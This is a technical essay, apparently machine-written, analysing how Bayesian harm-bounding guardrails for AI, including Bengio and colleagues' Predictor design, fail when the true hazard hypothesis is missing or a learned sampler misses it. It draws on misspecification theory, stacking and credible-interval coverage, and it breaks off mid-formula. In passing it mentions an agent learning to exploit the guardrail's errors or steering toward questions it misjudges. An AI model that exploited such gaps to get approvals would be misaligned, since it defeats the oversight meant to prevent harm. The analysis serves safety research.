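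The device example shows where the excess caution comes from. Suppose A is true and 20 of the 100 readings are anomalous, as A predicts. With the priors from case two and exact inference, C still has a posterior of 0.003. That is enough to keep it in the credible set, so the bound is 0.9 and the guardrail stops a harmless device. A guardrail that used the posterior average, 0.004, would let it run. C's posterior would need to fall below 0.0009 for C to leave the set, which takes about 150 readings.

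The experiment tests neither failure. The simulation draws $v^*$ from the same 1,024 lists that the prior covers, so the truth cannot be missing from the prior. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, also says that the experiments use toy settings where the Bayesian calculations can be exact, so there is no sampler that could miss a hypothesis. A test of the first failure could give $v^*$ an entry of 2, which no theory allows. A test of the second could replace the exact calculation with a learned sampler.

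### What the 2024 bounds leave open

In a forum post introducing the paper by Bengio and colleagues, a co-author wrote that the work assumes access to a Bayesian oracle, and he agreed that obtaining one is probably the hard part. The paper lists efficient estimation of the posterior as an open problem and suggests amortized inference, supported by Monte Carlo methods. Finding a cautious but plausible theory quickly enough to use while an agent is running is a separate problem, for which the paper suggests sampling at a low temperature to concentrate the draws on high-scoring theories.

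They also ask how to correct conservatively for a learned predictor's errors, and how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions has not learned to exploit those errors. In the talk abstract *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, Bengio raises a related worry that the optimization used to train the network could create loopholes with an optimistic bias about harm. The theorems contain no term for such a bias.

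The paper's most relevant suggestion about the prior is to derive bounds from partial explanations, much as people tell cautious stories about what could go wrong. According to the paper, this might remove the need for a single theory that correctly describes the whole world. A partial theory of the device would still have to include the hazard.

### A guarantee relative to the posterior

The 2026 paper on the disinterested Predictor instead bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the true distribution $P^*$ from $P_n$, the exact posterior after $n$ observations, and state their guarantee relative to $P_n$.

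Their guardrail works with log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a probability $p$. It compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases an output with the log-odds if the system withholds it, and withholds the output if the increase reaches a threshold. For the device, let release mean leaving it running and withholding mean switching it off. Suppose that a switched-off device has a 0.0005 probability of harm under every hypothesis. The old threshold of 0.01 then corresponds to an increase of 3.0. Leaving the device running gives these increases:

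| Situation after 100 readings | According to the Predictor | According to $P_n$ | In truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| C missing from the prior | 0.69 | 0.69 | 9.80 |
| C missed by the sampler | 0.69 | 7.05 | 9.80 |

In both rows the guardrail lets the device run. Under the paper's definition, a Predictor is dangerous if its guarded use increases the log-odds of harm, as measured by $P_n$, by more than a chosen limit. With a limit of 3.0, the Predictor that misses C is dangerous, but the Predictor in case one is not, because it agrees with $P_n$ perfectly. Bengio and colleagues explain that this definition turns the usual question of whether a trained system will generalize to new situations into a question of optimization. The definition leaves open whether $P_n$ itself accounts for the hazards.

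The theorem sorts Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures their distance from $P_n$. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be the most by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. Then at every step of training

$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R.$$

The proof adds up the bands, so a small bound depends on the two factors being small. The paper's reason for expecting $R$ to be tiny is that the harms it considers require many coordinated errors. Its example is a chatbot that damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical turns in each user's conversations. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. The paper gives the 1% only as an illustration,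 and the theorem does not assume independence.

The device needs only one wrong estimate, and the same calculation for a single error gives 1%. Errors from a missed hypothesis are also not independent. A network that never learned to consider C will understate harm on every question that depends on C, even if no goal or reward pushes it to. Such a network meets the formal definition of dangerous, but the argument that dangerous networks are rare is weak for networks of this kind. Bengio and colleagues set aside honest, uncoordinated mistakes, and they say they have not formally established that $R$ is small for any specific scenario. Searching for dangerous Predictors within a band could refute the claim that $R$ is small, but finding none would not prove it.

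The safety argument also requires guardrail adequacy, which means that a guardrail using $P_n$ itself would keep the total increase in the log-odds of harm within the allowed limit across its whole sequence of approvals. Checking each output does not guarantee this, because many small increases can add up to a large one, so the developers have to verify or assume it. For readers who doubt that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small, an appendix adds a simpler result that the deployed system is safe in the limit if the Predictor converges to $P_n$ and the guardrail is adequate. But adequacy is also judged using $P_n$, and case one passes with a log-odds increase of 0.69.

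### Assuming that the Predictor reaches the posterior

The 2026 paper assumes that the Predictor converges to $P_n$, in the sense that the share of deployment questions on which the two differ by more than a shrinking margin goes to zero as training continues. From this Bengio and colleagues derive a property they call epistemic caution. For a small number $\rho$, training also drives to zero the share of questions on which the Predictor's answer is within $\rho/2$ of 0 or 1 while the posterior's is more than $\rho$ away from that extreme.

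With $\rho = 0.01$, case two is one of these questions, since the Predictor's estimate is 0.001 and the posterior is 0.37. The result therefore covers sampler failures, but it adds little to its own assumption. Every such question has a gap of more than $\rho/2$ between the estimate and the posterior, and the assumption already makes gaps that large rare. Case one never counts as a failure of caution, because the estimate equals the posterior.

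Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee concerns the share of questions on which the Predictor is overconfident. The paper acknowledges that after finite training a Predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions, just as an established scientific theory can fail when experiments reach a new regime. A question about an unfamiliar hazard could well be one of these. An agent looking for approvals might also steer towards the questions on which the guardrail is wrong, making them less rare. The paper does not analyse adversarial questions.

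The paper responds to the objection that exact inference is intractable and data are finite by limiting its accuracy claims to cases with enough computation and data. Until then, it recommends a margin for approximation error and abstention when uncertainty is large. For the device, the sampler error is 0.365 and the threshold is 0.01, so a margin wide enough to cover the error would block every action. The developers would also have to know the size of the error, and the paper leaves measuring it to future work. Abstention would not help in case two either, since the Predictor's answer of 0.001 shows no sign of uncertainty.

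Two requirements in the design could make a missed hypothesis less likely. First, training must give questions about harm a minimum weight, so that errors on them affect the loss. Second, if a question involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include the statement that the claim is true. For example, if an engineer had written in the log that the readings point to hazard C, and the question included that entry, the Explainer would have to propose C, and the Predictor would then have to give it a probability. The second requirement does not help with a hazard that nobody has mentioned.

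## M-closed, M-complete and M-open model classes

The guarantees of 2024 and 2026 both assume that the hypothesis class contains a correct hypothesis. Statisticians, who usually call hypotheses models, also have to consider whether the truth is among the models they compare. In their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three situations, using M for the list of models. The situation is M-closed if the truth is on the list, M-complete if it is not on the list but the analyst can describe it, and M-open if it is not on the list and the analyst cannot describe it. The situation determines what a posterior probability means, and so what an average weighted by posterior probabilities means.

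### Where the truth stands

In an M-closed problem, the true model is on the analyst's list of candidates, but the analyst does not know which one it is. Suppose someone picks one of three dice, with 6, 8 or 12 sides, rolls it out of sight and calls out the results. A listener who lists those three dice as the candidates has an M-closed problem.

In an M-complete problem, the truth is not among the candidate models. The analyst has a description of the truth, called a belief model, but cannot use it directly. For example, an engineer may trust a detailed simulation of a bridge but choose among quick formulas for daily work because the simulation takes a month to run.

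In an M-open problem, the truth is not among the candidate models, and nobody can write it down. *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size* (Clarke, Clarke and Yu, 2013) gives the example of Shakespeare's collected works, read as a sequence of letters. A program can guess the next letter better than chance, but it makes no sense to model the process that produced the letters. An analyst can only compare such programs with each other.

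Later authors draw the line between M-complete and M-open in different places. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, report that for Bernardo and Smith an M-open truth exists but nobody can specify it. Le and Clarke use the term only for problems in which nobody can even conceive of a true model. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference Using General Divergence Criteria*, take the truth to be what a decision maker would believe after unlimited reflection. Any practical model only approximates those beliefs, so they treat realistic problems as M-open. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) also describes an "M-completed" view, which drops the idea of a true model but keeps a trusted reference model.

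A more practical test, used in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023), is whether the analyst has formulated an acceptable belief model. It suits a harm estimator best because it depends on what the designers have managed to describe, and they can check that.

### What the posterior probability of a hypothesis means

In an M-closed problem, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is the probability that it is true. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, derives this from a decision problem. If an analyst receives a reward of 1 for naming the true model and 0 for naming any other, the expected reward for naming a model is its posterior probability. Averaging the models' harm predictions, weighted by these probabilities, gives the probability of harm given the data and the prior.

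Outside the M-closed class, the true model is not on the list, so no choice from the list can earn the reward. In case one, A is false even though its posterior probability is almost 1. That probability still has a meaning, but a weaker one than it would have if the list included the true model.

One possibility is to treat it as a relative score. A's log-likelihood of −63.90 nats is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities A gave to the 100 readings. Forecasters call this a log score and use it to compare forecasts. As *Bayesian comparison of stochastic models of dispersion* (2022) points out, this interpretation does not require the M-closed assumption. A scored 15.56 nats higher than B, so A predicted the readings better than B did, whether or not C exists.

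Jewson and colleagues describe another possibility, in which the prior and posterior give the probability that each hypothesis is the closest to the truth in KL divergence. In case one, the posterior then correctly gives a probability close to 1 that A is closer than B.

Neither interpretation justifies the harm estimate of 0.001. Success in predicting readings is evidence for a hypothesis's harm prediction if the list contains the true hypothesis, because that hypothesis gets both right. But if A is only the better of two wrong predictors of readings, its success is little evidence about harm, since none of the 100 readings tested its harm prediction. The average would then weight each hypothesis's harm prediction by how well it had predicted readings.

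Statisticians disagree about whether to use priors when they know that every model is wrong. *Discrimination for Two Way Models with Insurance Application* (2010) calls them inappropriate outside M-closed. Le and Clarke allow a "pseudo-belief", the weight that someone would give a model in advance as a tool for prediction. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) assumes that its users are comfortable with such priors. It cites an argument that averaging can predict better than any single selected model even if the whole class is wrong, because a combination can come closer to the truth. That is a good argument for quantities whose outcomes are eventually observed, since forecasters can check whether the average did better, but it gives little support to an estimate of a harm that has never occurred.

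### Model averaging and stacking

The harm estimator uses Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model's predictions by its posterior probability. In M-closed problems, this is optimal on average over truths drawn from the prior. In M-open problems, the usual alternative is to judge models by cross-validation, fitting them to part of the data and testing their predictions on the rest.

Stacking, which blended A and B in case one, chooses its weights by cross-validation. David Wolpert introduced it in 1992 for combining single-valued predictions. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended it to whole probability distributions. Let $q_{ik}$ be the probability that model $k$ gives to observation $i$ after a fit to all the other observations. With $n$ observations and $K$ models, stacking picks the weights $w_1, \dots,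 w_K$, none of them negative and together adding up to one, that maximize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\left(w_1 q_{i1} + w_2 q_{i2} + \dots + w_K q_{iK}\right).$$

This sum is the log score of the combined predictions. Calculating it exactly would require fitting every model $n$ times, so the 2017 paper approximates it by reweighting draws from a single fit of each model. The weights are not meant as probabilities that the models are true. *Bayesian Model Averaging in the M-Open Framework* (2013), by Clyde and Iversen, similarly treats models as actions to choose among rather than as unknown states of the world.

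In their simplest comparison, Yao and colleagues drew data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidate models were normal distributions with the same variance and integer means from 1 to 8. As the sample grew, model averaging put all its weight on the model centred at 3. That model loses 0.08 nats per observation relative to the truth, while a 60:40 blend of the models centred at 3 and 4 loses only about 0.01. Over 500 repetitions, with 200 test points from the true distribution, stacking had a better average log score than model averaging except at extremely small sample sizes.

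They then fixed the sample at 15 observations and added copies of the model centred at 4. Under equal priors, each copy gave that model more prior weight, and model averaging's predictions got worse. Stacking's predictions stayed the same apart from numerical noise.

Model averaging can also give untrustworthy weights in an M-closed problem, even though the correct hypothesis is on the list. In another simulation, the true regression had 15 explanatory variables, and the candidates used the first variable, the first two, and so on up to all 15. With large samples, almost every method found the full model, but model averaging did not. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the priors on the regression coefficients. They explain that widening a prior from a scale of 10 to 100 or 1,000 may make no practical difference to the plausible values of a coefficient, yet it divides the model's posterior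 probability by roughly 10 or 100.

### Why stacking does not work for unprecedented harm

Stacking needs outcomes of the kind it is meant to predict. The device has produced 100 readings but no record of harm, so the weights can only be fitted to readings. In case one, this gives the 75:25 blend of A and B, with a harm estimate of 0.126. If C is added to the list, C alone predicts the same anomaly rate as the blend, and so does any mixture of the two. All of these therefore have the same stacking score, but their harm estimates range from 0.126 to 0.9.

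Records of harmless operation can also mislead stacking. Suppose one model holds that the device never causes harm, and another holds that it causes harm each day with an unknown probability, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1. Five days pass without harm. When each day is left out in turn, the first model predicts that it will be harmless with probability 1, and the second with probability 5/6. Stacking therefore puts all its weight on the first model and estimates the probability of harm as exactly 0. Model averaging with equal priors gives the second model a posterior probability of 1/7. That model predicts harm on the sixth day with probability 1/7, so the averaged estimate is 1/7 × 1/7 = 1/49, or about 0.02, and the guardrail stops the device.

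The statistician Aki Vehtari, a co-author of the 2017 paper, discusses a version of this example in *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*. Yao had worked out that stacking gives the simpler model a weight of 1 at any sample size, and Vehtari writes that he would not trust stacking in such a case. Cross-validation uses past observations as a stand-in for future ones, so it misses possibilities that are absent from the past observations. Vehtari compares this to estimating how common a rare disease is after examining hundreds of people, all of them healthy. The estimate then depends heavily on prior information, and he would insist on putting stronger information into the model.

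Even a few recorded harms may not be enough to give a hazard model much weight in stacking. Yao explains that, if the models differ clearly in where they predict well, a model's stacking weight is roughly the share of cases in which it predicts best. A hazard model that predicts best in one case out of 10,000 would get a weight of about 0.0001. Even if it predicted certain harm, it would add only about 0.0001 to the estimated probability of harm, including in the one case where it was right. A variant called hierarchical stacking lets the weights change with the circumstances, but where there are no recorded outcomes, the weights have to come from its prior and from data on other circumstances.

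The developers could collect the missing outcomes by running devices. If C is true, three independent runs would produce at least one harm with probability 0.999, but the guardrail is meant to prevent such harm. For a hazard with a probability of 0.01 per run, they would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They could also stack on near misses, which are more common. This would help only if the models that predict near misses well also predict harm well, and the developers would have no harm data to check this.

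### Using a belief model to judge harm predictions

In an M-complete problem, the analyst can also judge the simpler models against outcomes from the belief model, by calculating each simpler model's expected score if the belief model were true. Yao calls choosing weights this way reference-model stacking.

Suppose the engineers have a slow, detailed simulation of the device that agrees with C, while the guardrail has to answer within a second and can use only A and B. The simulation puts the probability of harm at 0.9. A's expected log score for predicting harm is then

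$$0.9 \ln 0.001 + 0.1 \ln 0.999 \approx -6.22,$$

and B's is $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. A predicts the readings better, but B predicts the harm far better. Reference-model stacking on harm would put all the weight on B, and the guardrail would stop the device with an estimate of 0.5. The engineers could run the simulation in advance on a sample of situations and use the results to set the weights for quick decisions later.

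Yao warns that useful reference models are hard to build, and that an analyst who has one probably does not need to average models. A guardrail might still need the averaging weights because the reference model is too slow. But if the engineers also left hazard C out of the simulation, the guardrail would approve A.

### Which case the harm estimator is in

A harm estimator is M-closed only if its class contains a hypothesis with a positive prior that correctly predicts both the data and the harm. The hypothesis need not be exactly right. Clarke and colleagues count a problem as M-closed if the error from an imperfect model is negligible compared with the other errors. Nott and colleagues call a model correct if the analyst is happy to act as if it were, as people call a clock correct when it keeps good enough time for their purposes. For the device, a hypothesis with an anomaly rate of 0.31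 and a harm probability of 0.85 would be good enough, but one with a rate of exactly 0.3 and a harm probability of 0.001 would not, however well it fitted the readings.

Case two is M-closed. C's exact posterior probability of 0.41 has its usual meaning even though the sampler fails to produce C. Case one is M-open because nobody has described C, but the builders treat it as M-closed when they read the average as a probability of harm. The 2026 design of Bengio and colleagues is M-closed by assumption.

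A designer who can describe the truth but cannot compute with it, like the engineers with the slow simulation, is in the M-complete case, because the estimator has to weigh other hypotheses instead. The posterior probabilities of A and B add up to one without the simulation, so they cannot be the hypotheses' probabilities of being true, even though the engineers know what they left out. If the engineers gave the simulation a prior and could calculate its likelihood, however slowly, the problem would become M-closed and only the computation would remain difficult.

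The classification therefore depends on which list of hypotheses one means. A designer may define a class of all computer programs and then build an estimator that can score only short ones. If the truth is a long program, the full class is M-closed and the class of short programs is M-complete, with the ideal average over all programs as the belief model. Nobody can compute that average, so it cannot serve as a reference model in practice.

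*A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* warns that treating an M-complete problem as M-closed often produces a biased predictor based on a wrong model. For M-open problems, Clarke and colleagues write that no one really knows which techniques work well. Vehtari thinks M-closed problems are rare and usually starts by assuming a problem is M-open. He moves to the M-completed view for some tasks once a model has passed enough checks that he trusts it. A guardrail's developers could do the same and treat posterior weights as scores until a model had passed checks on its harm predictions as well as its readings. For a harm that has never happened, those checks would have to rely on simulations or engineering knowledge.

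## What the exact posterior does when the truth is absent

In case one, the exact posterior concentrates on A, the wrong hypothesis that best fits the readings, and further readings push A's probability closer to 1. For a finite class of hypotheses, a short proof shows why this happens and how fast.

### Concentration on the KL-closest hypothesis

The KL divergence of a hypothesis $H$ from the true process $P^*$, the expected loss of log-likelihood per reading, is

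$$D(P^* \,\|\, H) = \sum_x P^*(x) \ln \frac{P^*(x)}{P(x \mid H)}.$$

For A this is $0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.2} + 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.8} \approx 0.028$ nats. For B it is about 0.184 nats.

Suppose the class is finite, every hypothesis in it has a positive prior, at least one has a finite divergence, and the readings are independent draws from $P^*$. Then the posterior probability of the hypotheses with the smallest divergence tends to 1.

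To prove this, let $H^*$ be one of the closest hypotheses and $H$ any hypothesis that is further away. After $n$ readings their log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{P(H \mid D)}{P(H^* \mid D)} = \ln\frac{P(H)}{P(H^*)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{P(x_i \mid H)}{P(x_i \mid H^*)}.$$

If we divide both sides by $n$, the prior term shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, and by the law of large numbers the average of the other terms tends to $D(P^* \| H^*) - D(P^* \| H)$, which is negative. The log-odds therefore fall without limit, at a steady average rate. If $H$ rules out a reading that can occur, its posterior probability becomes zero the first time that reading appears. Since the class is finite, the combined odds of all the more distant hypotheses also go to zero.

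The proof uses $P^*$ only as the source of the readings, so it holds whether or not $P^*$ is in the class. The posterior concentrates on the hypothesis in the class with the smallest divergence from $P^*$, which is $P^*$ itself, with divergence zero, if the class contains it.

For the device, A's lead over B grows by 0.156 nats per reading on average. An anomaly reduces the lead by 1.10 nats and a normal reading adds 0.69, so chance matters at first. About 8% of runs of 100 readings would contain at least 37 anomalies, leaving B enough probability for the guardrail to stop the device. With 1,000 readings, the chance that the guardrail stops the device is below one in ten million, so more data make the guardrail more likely to approve the hazard.

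Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set he called the asymptotic carrier, which can contain more than one point. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to very large classes and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates. They require that the prior put enough probability near the closest hypothesis and that the class not be too complex for the amount of data. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by examples that infinite classes need some condition beyond a positive prior near the closest hypothesis.

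### Close on the readings, far off on harm

The divergences above compare hypotheses only on what the device records. But each hypothesis also predicts harm, and one can compute a divergence for that prediction in the same way. In this example harm is independent of the readings under each hypothesis, so the two divergences simply add up:

| Hypothesis | Divergence per reading | Divergence on harm | Total |
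|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.028 | 5.892 | 5.920 |
| B | 0.184 | 0.368 | 0.552 |

B is much closer to the truth overall, but the posterior concentrates on A because the data contain readings and no harm outcomes, so only the first column affects it. If about one reading in 35 came with a record of whether a run of the device had caused harm, the posterior would concentrate on B instead.

Pinsker's inequality guarantees that a hypothesis with divergence $D$ gets the probability of any recorded event wrong by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. For A this limit is 0.119, and its anomaly rate is wrong by 0.1. A limit that covers harm would have to use the harm divergence, which gives about 1.7. That limit is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

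Two hypotheses can also assign the same probabilities to everything recorded but different probabilities to harm, as the two theories about the monitor did while it worked. Kleijn and van der Vaart discuss a version in which several members of the class are equally close to the truth because they differ only on outcomes that never occur. For example, a twin of A could have the same anomaly rate of 0.2 but a harm probability of 0.9. If the builders give the twin 5% of the prior they had meant for A, its share of the pair's combined probability will stay at 5% however many readings arrive. The harm estimate will approach 0.046 and the guardrail will stop the device. It would also stop a harmless device that produced the same readings, because the 5% comes entirely from the builders' judgement.

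In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues allow harm to be part of the observed state, in which case records of harm change the posterior. They also allow it to go unobserved, with something like a language model supplying the rule for what counts as harmful, "perhaps unreliably". They leave building a process that produces data about harm to future work.

Economists have the same difficulty with pseudo-true values, the parameter values at which a wrong model fits best. In an example from *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2024), a researcher fits a curve to the probability of some outcome and wants to know that probability under two conditions not yet observed. If the curve has the wrong shape and the researcher assumes no limit on how wrong it may be, any answer is compatible with any data.

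They then ask when a Bayesian who admits that the model may be wrong would still come to believe the pseudo-true value. Within the class of priors they study, this happens when the prior treats the model's error as negligible, and small changes to the prior can undo it. A guardrail developer who takes A's 0.001 at face value makes a similar assumption, that A's errors about the readings have no bearing on its predictions about harm.

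### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

The theorem does not determine how the posterior divides its probability when several hypotheses are equally close. One such case is the earlier example of a fair coin and two hypotheses biased in opposite directions, here with heads probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 and a prior of 0.5 each. Both hypotheses have a divergence of 0.144 nats per toss.

Each head moves the log-odds by $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ nats towards 0.75, and each tail moves them by the same amount towards 0.25. This random walk's typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses, to about 11 nats after 100 tosses and 110 after 10,000. A lead of 4.6 nats gives the leading hypothesis a posterior probability of 99%.

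With 53 heads and 47 tails, the odds are $3^6 = 729$ to 1 in favour of 0.75. The class contains no fair coin, and 53 heads are much less likely under 0.25 than under 0.75, so the posterior strongly favours 0.75 on a result that few people would see as evidence of bias. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the posterior puts more than 99% probability on one of the wrong hypotheses about 62% of the time. After 10,000 tosses, it does so 96% of the time. Two estimators that each used 100 tosses of a different fair coin would reach opposite conclusions, each with more than 99% certainty, about one time in five.

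Moving the hypotheses closer to the truth only delays the false certainty. *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection* (2025), which calls the problem Berk's paradox, uses a hypothesis of 0.45, and the equally distant rival is 0.55. Each step of the walk is then 0.20 nats, so reaching the same degree of false certainty takes about 30 times as many tosses.

Autzen (2018), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, argues that this is an unattractive feature of Bayesian inference. Since two equally wrong hypotheses deserve equal support, he would like the posterior of each to approach one half, or at least to become less and less likely to be extreme. He proves that neither happens when one hypothesis says the coin is "biased towards heads by more than some margin" and the other says it is "biased towards tails by more than the same margin". The posterior of each goes to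 0 or to 1, with equal probability.

Without the margin, the two rivals include biases arbitrarily close to zero, and the posterior probability of each behaves in the limit like a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. The posterior for the coin's probability of heads, however, correctly concentrates around 0.5. An analyst who also looked at that distribution would notice that something was wrong with the choice of rivals. The estimator in case one offers no such check, because A and B are single points with nothing in between.

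Exact ties may be rare, but the posterior can strongly favor the worse hypothesis even without one. Autzen agrees that the closer hypothesis wins in the long run when the distances differ. But if the coin lands heads with probability 0.51, which makes 0.75 the better hypothesis, there is still about a 24% chance after 100 tosses that the posterior puts more than 99% probability on 0.25.

Van Ommen's thesis *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified* (2015) notes that a posterior can take longer to concentrate on the best member of a wrong class than on the truth in a correct one. For example, if a coin's probability of heads is 0.6 and the prior is split equally between 0.25 and 0.75, there is about a 1 in 10 chance that the posterior does not yet favour 0.75 after 50 tosses. If the true probability were 0.75, that chance would be about 1 in 8,000.

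This false certainty also appears in research. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, argue that Bayesian methods often report implausibly high probabilities for evolutionary trees because of how they behave when models are nearly equally wrong. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) describes prominent applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience in which one model received almost all the probability, although other measures of fit showed no large differences.

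### Credible intervals with the wrong width

When the class contains a continuous range of hypotheses, such as every anomaly rate from 0 to 1, analysts usually report a credible interval, a range that holds, say, 95% of the posterior probability. If the model is correct and the data are plentiful, such intervals also have 95% coverage: if the data collection and analysis were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

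This stops being true under misspecification, as Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) show in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*. With enough data the posterior is approximately a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate. That estimate in turn varies from one dataset to the next around the KL-closest value. For a single parameter, the two variances are approximately

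$$\text{posterior: } \frac{1}{n}V^{-1}, \qquad \text{estimate: } \frac{1}{n}V^{-1} J\, V^{-1}.$$

$V$ measures how sharply the KL divergence rises on either side of its minimum. $J$ is the variance of the score, the slope of one observation's log-likelihood at that minimum. The second expression is called the sandwich covariance because $J$ sits between two copies of $V^{-1}$. If the model is correct, $J$ equals $V$ and the two variances are the same, but otherwise they generally differ and the credible interval has the wrong width.

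Their example is a model that assumes observations have an unknown mean and a variance of 1, when the real variance is $\sigma^2$. The posterior concentrates around the right mean, but its width doesn't depend on $\sigma$. If $\sigma = 3$, a 95% credible interval contains the mean only about 49% of the time. If $\sigma = 0.5$, nearly every interval contains the mean, so the intervals are wider than necessary.

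The device could have the same problem if its anomalies came in bursts. Suppose the readings come in blocks of ten identical readings, 30% of blocks are anomalous, and the estimator allows for every anomaly rate but assumes the readings are independent. From 1,000 readings it reports a 95% interval of about ±0.028 around the observed rate. But those readings contain only 100 independent blocks, so the observed rate has a standard deviation of 0.046, and the interval contains the true rate of 0.3 only about 41% of the time. More readings narrow the interval and reduce the error in the same proportion, so the coverage never reaches 95%.

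Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reports that the sandwich covariance is the smallest variance an unbiased estimate of the KL-closest value can have when the true model is unknown. A posterior narrower than that overstates the precision of the estimate. An analyst can widen the interval to match, but it will still be an interval for the KL-closest value. In case one, the posterior's standard deviation for the probability of harm is about 0.0002, and the true probability is more than 4,000 standard deviations away, a gap too large to close by adjusting for the variability of the readings.

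Andrews and colleagues construct intervals for the quantity of interest that get wider as the model's fit gets worse. Under the priors they consider, these intervals have correct coverage on average, with no limit on the size of the model's error. They contrast this with the seemingly natural approach of fixing a limit on the error and keeping every parameter value whose error falls within it. The range of values kept then shrinks as the fit gets worse, because fewer values meet the limit. A harm estimator would be following the first approach if it became less certain about harm when its hypotheses fitted badly, but it would need a test of fit to do so.

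### When the KL-closest value is still useful

In the example with bursts, the posterior was too narrow but centred on the right rate. This can happen whenever the error in the model doesn't affect the quantity of interest. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of fitting a curve through noisy data, where analysts often assume that the noise is normally distributed. Under suitable conditions, the posterior still converges to the true curve when the noise has another distribution. This is because the normal likelihood penalizes squared distance from the curve, and the true curve, which gives the average at each point, minimizes the expected squared distance whatever the distribution of the noise.

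Some analysts use a wrong model on purpose. Bochkina explains that the right model may take too long to compute, so they replace a complicated pattern of dependence with a simpler one that covers only pairs of variables. They usually assume that the KL-closest value is the one they want, or set up the model so that it is.

Sometimes an estimate converges to a different quantity with a similar name. Andrews and colleagues discuss a policymaker who wants to base a subsidy on a treatment's average effect on everyone. Under certain assumptions, a standard estimator converges to the average effect on only those people whose treatment changes in response to a particular outside influence. That average is meaningful, but using it could lead the policymaker to set the wrong subsidy.

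The KL-closest hypothesis would be useful for estimating harm if being accurate about the readings made it accurate about harm too. For instance, the readings might be temperatures, and engineers might know that the device fails above a certain temperature. A hypothesis that predicted the temperatures well would then also predict failures well, even if it was wrong about why the device was heating up. The anomaly counts in case one have no such connection to harm.

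### The defence that wrong models can predict well

Defenders of Bayesian inference can point out that the posterior average predicts well even when every hypothesis is false. Let $m(D)$ be the probability that the estimator gave the whole sequence of readings, predicting them one at a time and updating after each. This is the sum of prior times likelihood over the class, so it is at least as large as any single term in the sum. Taking logarithms gives, for every hypothesis $H$,

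$$-\ln m(D) \le -\ln P(D \mid H) + \ln \frac{1}{P(H)}.$$

The left side is the estimator's total log loss. It exceeds the best hypothesis's loss by at most $\ln(1/P(H))$, for any sequence of readings of any length. Van Ommen credits Andrew Barron with a 1998 result of this kind for expected loss, and stresses that it holds even if the class is completely wrong. In case one, the estimator does fairly well even though its prior omits the true hypothesis, C. Its loss over 100 readings is at most $63.90 + 0.69 = 64.59$ nats, compared with 61.09 for C.

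The guarantee compares the estimator with the best hypothesis in the class, which may be poor. In the coin example, the average of the two hypotheses gives heads a probability of 0.5 before the first toss, which is the true value. The predictions get worse as the estimator learns from the data, because the posterior concentrates on one hypothesis and the predicted probability moves to around 0.25 or 0.75. The estimator then loses about 0.14 nats per toss relative to the truth.

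Predictions with low log loss can also do poorly by another standard. Van Ommen explains that an average of hypotheses can achieve a low log loss without resembling any of them, so a link between log loss and squared error that holds for each hypothesis can fail for the average. This failure is part of the problem in the regression experiment that Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) report in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*.

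Above all, the guarantee covers only predictions whose outcomes enter the data. If harm outcomes were recorded along with the readings, the guarantee would cover harm too, and the estimator would eventually correct itself, though possibly slowly. Each accident is 500 times as probable under B as under A, so each one reduces A's lead by 6.2 nats. After 100 readings with 30 anomalies, the guardrail would stop the device at the second accident. After 1,000 readings with 300 anomalies, A's lead would be so large that the guardrail would not stop the device until the 25th.

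## How a learned sampler loses hypotheses that have posterior support

In case two, the trained network almost never returns C, although C has a posterior probability of 0.41. This can happen even when only the exact posterior satisfies the training objective perfectly. Training usually checks the network on hypotheses it produces itself, so a hypothesis it rarely produces has almost no effect on the result.

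### Building a hypothesis one choice at a time

A GFlowNet starts with an empty object and adds one piece at a time until the object is complete. For the device, suppose the first choice is between "harmless fault" and "hazard". Choosing "harmless fault" completes hypothesis A, while choosing "hazard" leads to another choice, between B and C. At each step the network assigns probabilities to the options and samples one. If it chooses "hazard" with probability 0.5 and then C with probability 0.5, a quarter of its draws will be C. A complete sequence of choices is called a trajectory.

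The network should produce each hypothesis in proportion to its score, $R(H) = P(H)\,P(D \mid H)$. A common training objective, trajectory balance, replaces the denominator of Bayes' rule, which is the sum $Z$ of all the scores, with a learned number $Z_\theta$. For a trajectory $\tau$ that ends in hypothesis $H$, the loss is

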